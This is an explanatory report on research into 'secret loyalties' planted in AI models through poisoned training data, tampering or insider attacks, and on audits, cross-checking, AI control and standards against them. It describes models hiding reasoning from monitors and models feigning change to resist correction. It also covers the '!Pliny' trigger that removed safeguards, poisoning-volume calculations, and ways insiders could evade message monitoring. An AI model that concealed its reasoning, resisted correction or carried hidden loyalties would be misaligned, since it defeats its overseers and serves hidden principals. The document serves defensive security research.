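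The news about concealment since May has been worse for defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and tracks how easily people can tell what the models are doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

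AISI ran a test that bears directly on Banerjee's comparison with the monitored sleeper agent, giving models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can do this can leave less for a monitor to read, although solving a mathematics problem is not the same as planning to deceive someone.

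AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had trouble sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

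## How does he think secret loyalties can be prevented?

Banerjee draws on the distinction in information security between confidentiality and integrity. Protecting a model's confidentiality means stopping thieves from copying it. Protecting its integrity means stopping anyone from secretly changing the model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. He thinks integrity gets too little attention. A company could keep its weights safe from theft and still release a model that someone had secretly trained to serve their own interests.

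Banerjee made this case in *Why securing AI model weights isn't enough*, his first post on The Substrate, the newsletter of the IAPS compute policy team. The research institute RAND had already published a framework for protecting weights from theft, and Banerjee and Aarne wrote *AI Integrity* to begin developing one for tampering.

### How tampering works

The post and the report open with the same imagined attack. In late 2028, Chinese intelligence officers plant poisoned code in public repositories, and a leading American coding agent learns from it to add subtle bugs to American software. The agent's developer takes nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

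In the post, Banerjee doubted his own scenario. A backdoor that activates in every American codebase would activate often, so testers might well catch it before release. One that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide but does less damage. A scheming model could avoid this trade-off by deciding when to act.

Attackers would mainly work through training data. Much of the data for the first, largest stage of training comes from the public web, so outsiders can plant text there, but they can't control whether it gets past the developer's filters or whether its effects last through later training. The data for later stages is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that get past them.

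Outsiders have already managed simple versions. In the post, Banerjee described how Grok 4 had learned from the many jailbreak prompts that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted on X, so that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee thought this was an accident and knew of no evidence that Pliny had poisoned public repositories on purpose. In the later report, Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny did place malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned a similar weakness from it. Both cases involve a trigger that unlocks forbidden answers, which is far simpler than lasting loyalty to a principal.

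Banerjee expects an attacker to use an automated AI researcher to insert a secret loyalty, because one person probably couldn't do it without a lot of help from AI. The loyalty would also have to survive later training. If the attacker inserted it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, three more months of ordinary training might erase it. So the model would have to learn to resist correction, for example by pretending to have changed when it suspected that someone was trying to remove the loyalty. Inserting it at the end of the run wouldn't avoid this problem, because companies keep training their models after release. Banerjee wonders whether developers could likewise train models to resist having a loyalty inserted, but he isn't sure.

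### Five advantages over misalignment

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than misalignment. All five start from the fact that secret loyalties, unlike misalignment, are created deliberately by someone.

One reason Banerjee thinks secret loyalties could be detected is that defenders might learn to find them by planting their own. A defender with at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker could plant the same kind of loyalty in a test model, study the traces it left, and look for them in other models. Attackers will often want to confirm that the loyalty took hold, so some way of detecting it should exist. Banerjee calls this a "pretty weak claim" because he is saying only that such a method is possible.

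An experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite provides some evidence against even that hope. A language model received an exact description of a poisoning attack and the behaviour it caused, but still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. The experiment tested only the filtering of training data, so a finished model might still carry a recognisable trace. An attacker's own test could also depend on something that only the attacker knows, such as a password.

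Banerjee also thinks defenders can concentrate on what people tell AI systems to do. If the attacker uses an automated researcher, a human has to instruct it at some point, in something close to ordinary language and in enough detail to direct the work. Those instructions should stay readable even if the AI's own reasoning becomes too hard to follow.

In his 2025 post, Banerjee suggested two ways an insider could get around message monitoring. The insider could pass the work off as a test of the company's defences, or first train a model to understand a private code and then give it orders in that code. Monitoring messages also does nothing against an outsider who poisons public data, and a loyal model that trains its own successor needs no new instructions. The company would have to catch the original request, which might come from an executive who could switch off the monitoring.

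The most useful advantage in practice is that rival companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty. If Anthropic's model secretly served one person, OpenAI's and Google's probably would not, and a government could have the three check one another's work. By contrast, all three could be misaligned at once, because alignment is equally hard for every company. Banerjee allows that one company might solve alignment while others don't, in which case cross-checking would help against misalignment too.

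Cross-checking fails if one attacker reaches every leading company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no rival's model can check its work. Banerjee thinks the second outcome is more likely than not, because he expects AI progress to speed up sharply. He sees no easy remedy for such a lead, since using antitrust law against a company that is winning on merit would go against the spirit of that law. He still wants governments to cross-check models, but does not expect this to solve the problem completely. The risk of one attacker reaching every company also deserves more weight than he gives it. Pliny's writing affected models from two companies in two countries, which suggests that companies training on the same public text can have their models poisoned by the same material.

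Banerjee argues that defenders need to catch each principal only once. If investigators trace a loyalty to a researcher, the company can fire that person, prosecutors can bring charges, and other developers can refuse to hire them. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence. Fixing one misaligned model gives no such assurance, because the next training run may go wrong for the same reasons. He admits that the argument is weaker for states, which are hard to expel from a network and hard to prosecute, though exposure still does them some harm. It is also weaker for a chief executive because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, senior leaders may influence internal reviews.

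### Testing for loyalty to particular people

Banerjee's remaining reason is that few principals are worth testing for. He counts about 25 of high priority: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and its allies, and the heads of AI companies. Insiders with access to training systems add another 500 to 2,000 of low priority. An auditor can list these people and test a model for loyalty to each, but nobody can list all the aims a misaligned model might have.

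The length of the list matters because tests sometimes raise false alarms. To use invented figures, suppose an auditor runs 20 test scenarios for each principal and 1% of tests wrongly indicate a loyalty. Checking 25 principals would take 500 tests and produce about 5 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. Checking 2,000 would take 40,000 tests and produce about 400 false alarms, each casting suspicion on a named person.

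The auditor could investigate only principals who set off at least three alarms. If the errors are independent, about one principal in 1,000 would do so by chance, or about 2 in the longer list. But the auditor would then miss a loyalty that appeared in only one or two of the 20 scenarios.

A list of 2,000 is manageable if the loyalty shows up often in testing. It is harder to catch a model that recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, so Banerjee says the tests must be highly realistic. A model that becomes helpful-only when given a password poses a different problem, because it need not favour anyone on the list.

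"Strictly easier" is therefore too strong, because secret loyalties are harder to deal with in at least one respect. The person behind one can read the company's filters, choose the best moment and mislead the investigators afterwards, while misalignment has no such person behind it. Banerjee's other phrase, "structurally easier", is more defensible, at least while several companies have comparable models and the suspect does not run the company under investigation. He adds that easier does not mean easy, and he is not confident that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place.

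### What companies could adopt now

In his 2025 post, Banerjee divided the safeguards into two kinds. The first was security measures that mostly needed to be adopted, such as tamper-proof logs, approval by several people for important changes, and monitoring of AI systems. He thought these would slow companies down somewhat and require moderately hard engineering, but little new research. The second was auditing models and filtering data, which he considered fundamentally difficult.

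One example of the first kind is a defence against swapping, in which an attacker secretly replaces a company's model with a poisoned copy. The company can compute a hash of the approved weights and regularly compare it with the hash of the model in use. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The company can also require several people to approve each release. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters by planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filters catch them.

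They are less confident than Banerjee was that security mainly requires adopting existing measures. Hashes work poorly during training because the weights keep changing, and a full record of every training step would require enormous storage. They write that stopping the most capable states involves unsolved research problems. The split still makes sense for ordinary insiders and criminals, but not for the states Banerjee worries about.

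Data filtering is hard partly because a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to compromise a model. The report cites an Anthropic study in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9% of the poisoned data. To get 287,000 tokens past the filter, an attacker would need to plant about 287 million, or 0.00029% of the total. With a 99% filter, the attacker would need about 29 million. A better filter forces the attacker to plant more data, but real filters also remove good data, which their calculation doesn't account for.

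Banerjee suggested another approach for companies that can prove nobody has altered their training data. They could run all of that data through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, which might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and it could miss triggers that never appear in the data. He described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it took on the aims of the evil one from the first film, though they hadn't trained it to.

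*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions failed. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want audits to combine both kinds of access. In case a compromised model goes undetected, they also recommend AI control, which means treating a model as untrusted, limiting what it can do and monitoring it while it works.

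Banerjee and Aarne argue that market pressure alone will not pay for these measures. MATS lists security standards against secret loyalties among Banerjee's past work, and he and Aarne have published a proposal for such standards. They want NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into an operation. The government could then favour companies that meet the standards when it buys AI.

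They also recommend new federal research programmes, a centre where companies and security agencies can share warnings, and exercises in which government teams try to break into AI companies while private specialists try to corrupt test models. The exercises would begin with one or two volunteers, and by the third year the government could make them mandatory for large federal contractors. Their precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in American military networks.

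### Deterring the attacker

Banerjee wants planting a secret loyalty to be hard enough, and the consequences of being caught severe enough, that a rational attacker would not try. He does not think defenders have to make it impossible. Deterring attackers requires a credible means of detection, which he assigns to AI integrity research, and a credible response, which he assigns to institutional design, including how institutions investigate incidents.

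The more an attacker hopes to gain, the more Banerjee's approach relies on detection. If an attacker has an even chance of being caught, the penalty has to outweigh the prize. If the chance is 90%, a penalty worth a ninth of the prize is enough. Few penalties could match the prize of taking over a country, so most of the deterrence in that case has to come from a high chance of detection. Detection also has to come early, while somebody still has the power to punish the attacker.

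The legal response also has gaps. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge other insiders under the main computer crime statute, but the two know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who corrupt a model using access they legitimately have. The statute might therefore not cover an executive who planted a loyalty for personal gain.

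FAI builds on *AI Integrity* but asks who would catch a secret loyalty to somebody in the government. The agencies able to test the leading models all belong to the executive branch, which also buys from AI companies, licenses exports of chips and enforces antitrust law. An official there could want a secret loyalty and have the power to press a company for one. The official could also press several companies at once, which would undermine Banerjee's hope that the companies' models can check one another. FAI wants Congress to create an independent evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

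The objection points to a weakness in the report, because Banerjee and Aarne give much of the testing to executive agencies but leave American officials off their list of likely attackers. Banerjee did include American officials among his 25 principals in May.

### Oversight of the government's own AI

Banerjee has since turned to the government's use of AI. MATS lists his current interests as modernising checks and balances for an age of advanced AI, automating oversight of the AI that governments use, and shaping the character of those systems. The reports he describes on his MATS page are projects for fellows to carry out.

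Banerjee expects Congress to fall further behind in checking the executive branch as agencies use AI to make too many decisions too quickly for human overseers to review. He wants a "Plan A" report on how the executive branch should use AI. It would cover AI systems that follow the law, help for whistleblowers, and computing power for Congress comparable to the executive branch's.

He proposes automating oversight with AI auditors that preserve privacy. Agencies often resist scrutiny by citing classified information or executive privilege. An AI auditor could, in principle, weaken that objection by examining secret records and passing on only its findings. A fellow would interview people who do oversight work now, propose reforms and take them to policymakers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes related proposals, including comprehensive logs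 of government AI use and automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. Forethought expects AI systems to be easier to audit than officials because they "think out loud", an advantage that will shrink if models do more of their reasoning unseen.

A government AI model that openly obeys a leader can help that leader seize power even if nobody has tampered with it. Forethought wants published rules that stop government models from assisting a coup without making them refuse legitimate work, and suggests deciding many borderline cases in advance. Banerjee and Aarne's proposed standard would support such rules by giving users proof of which published specification a developer used to train a model.
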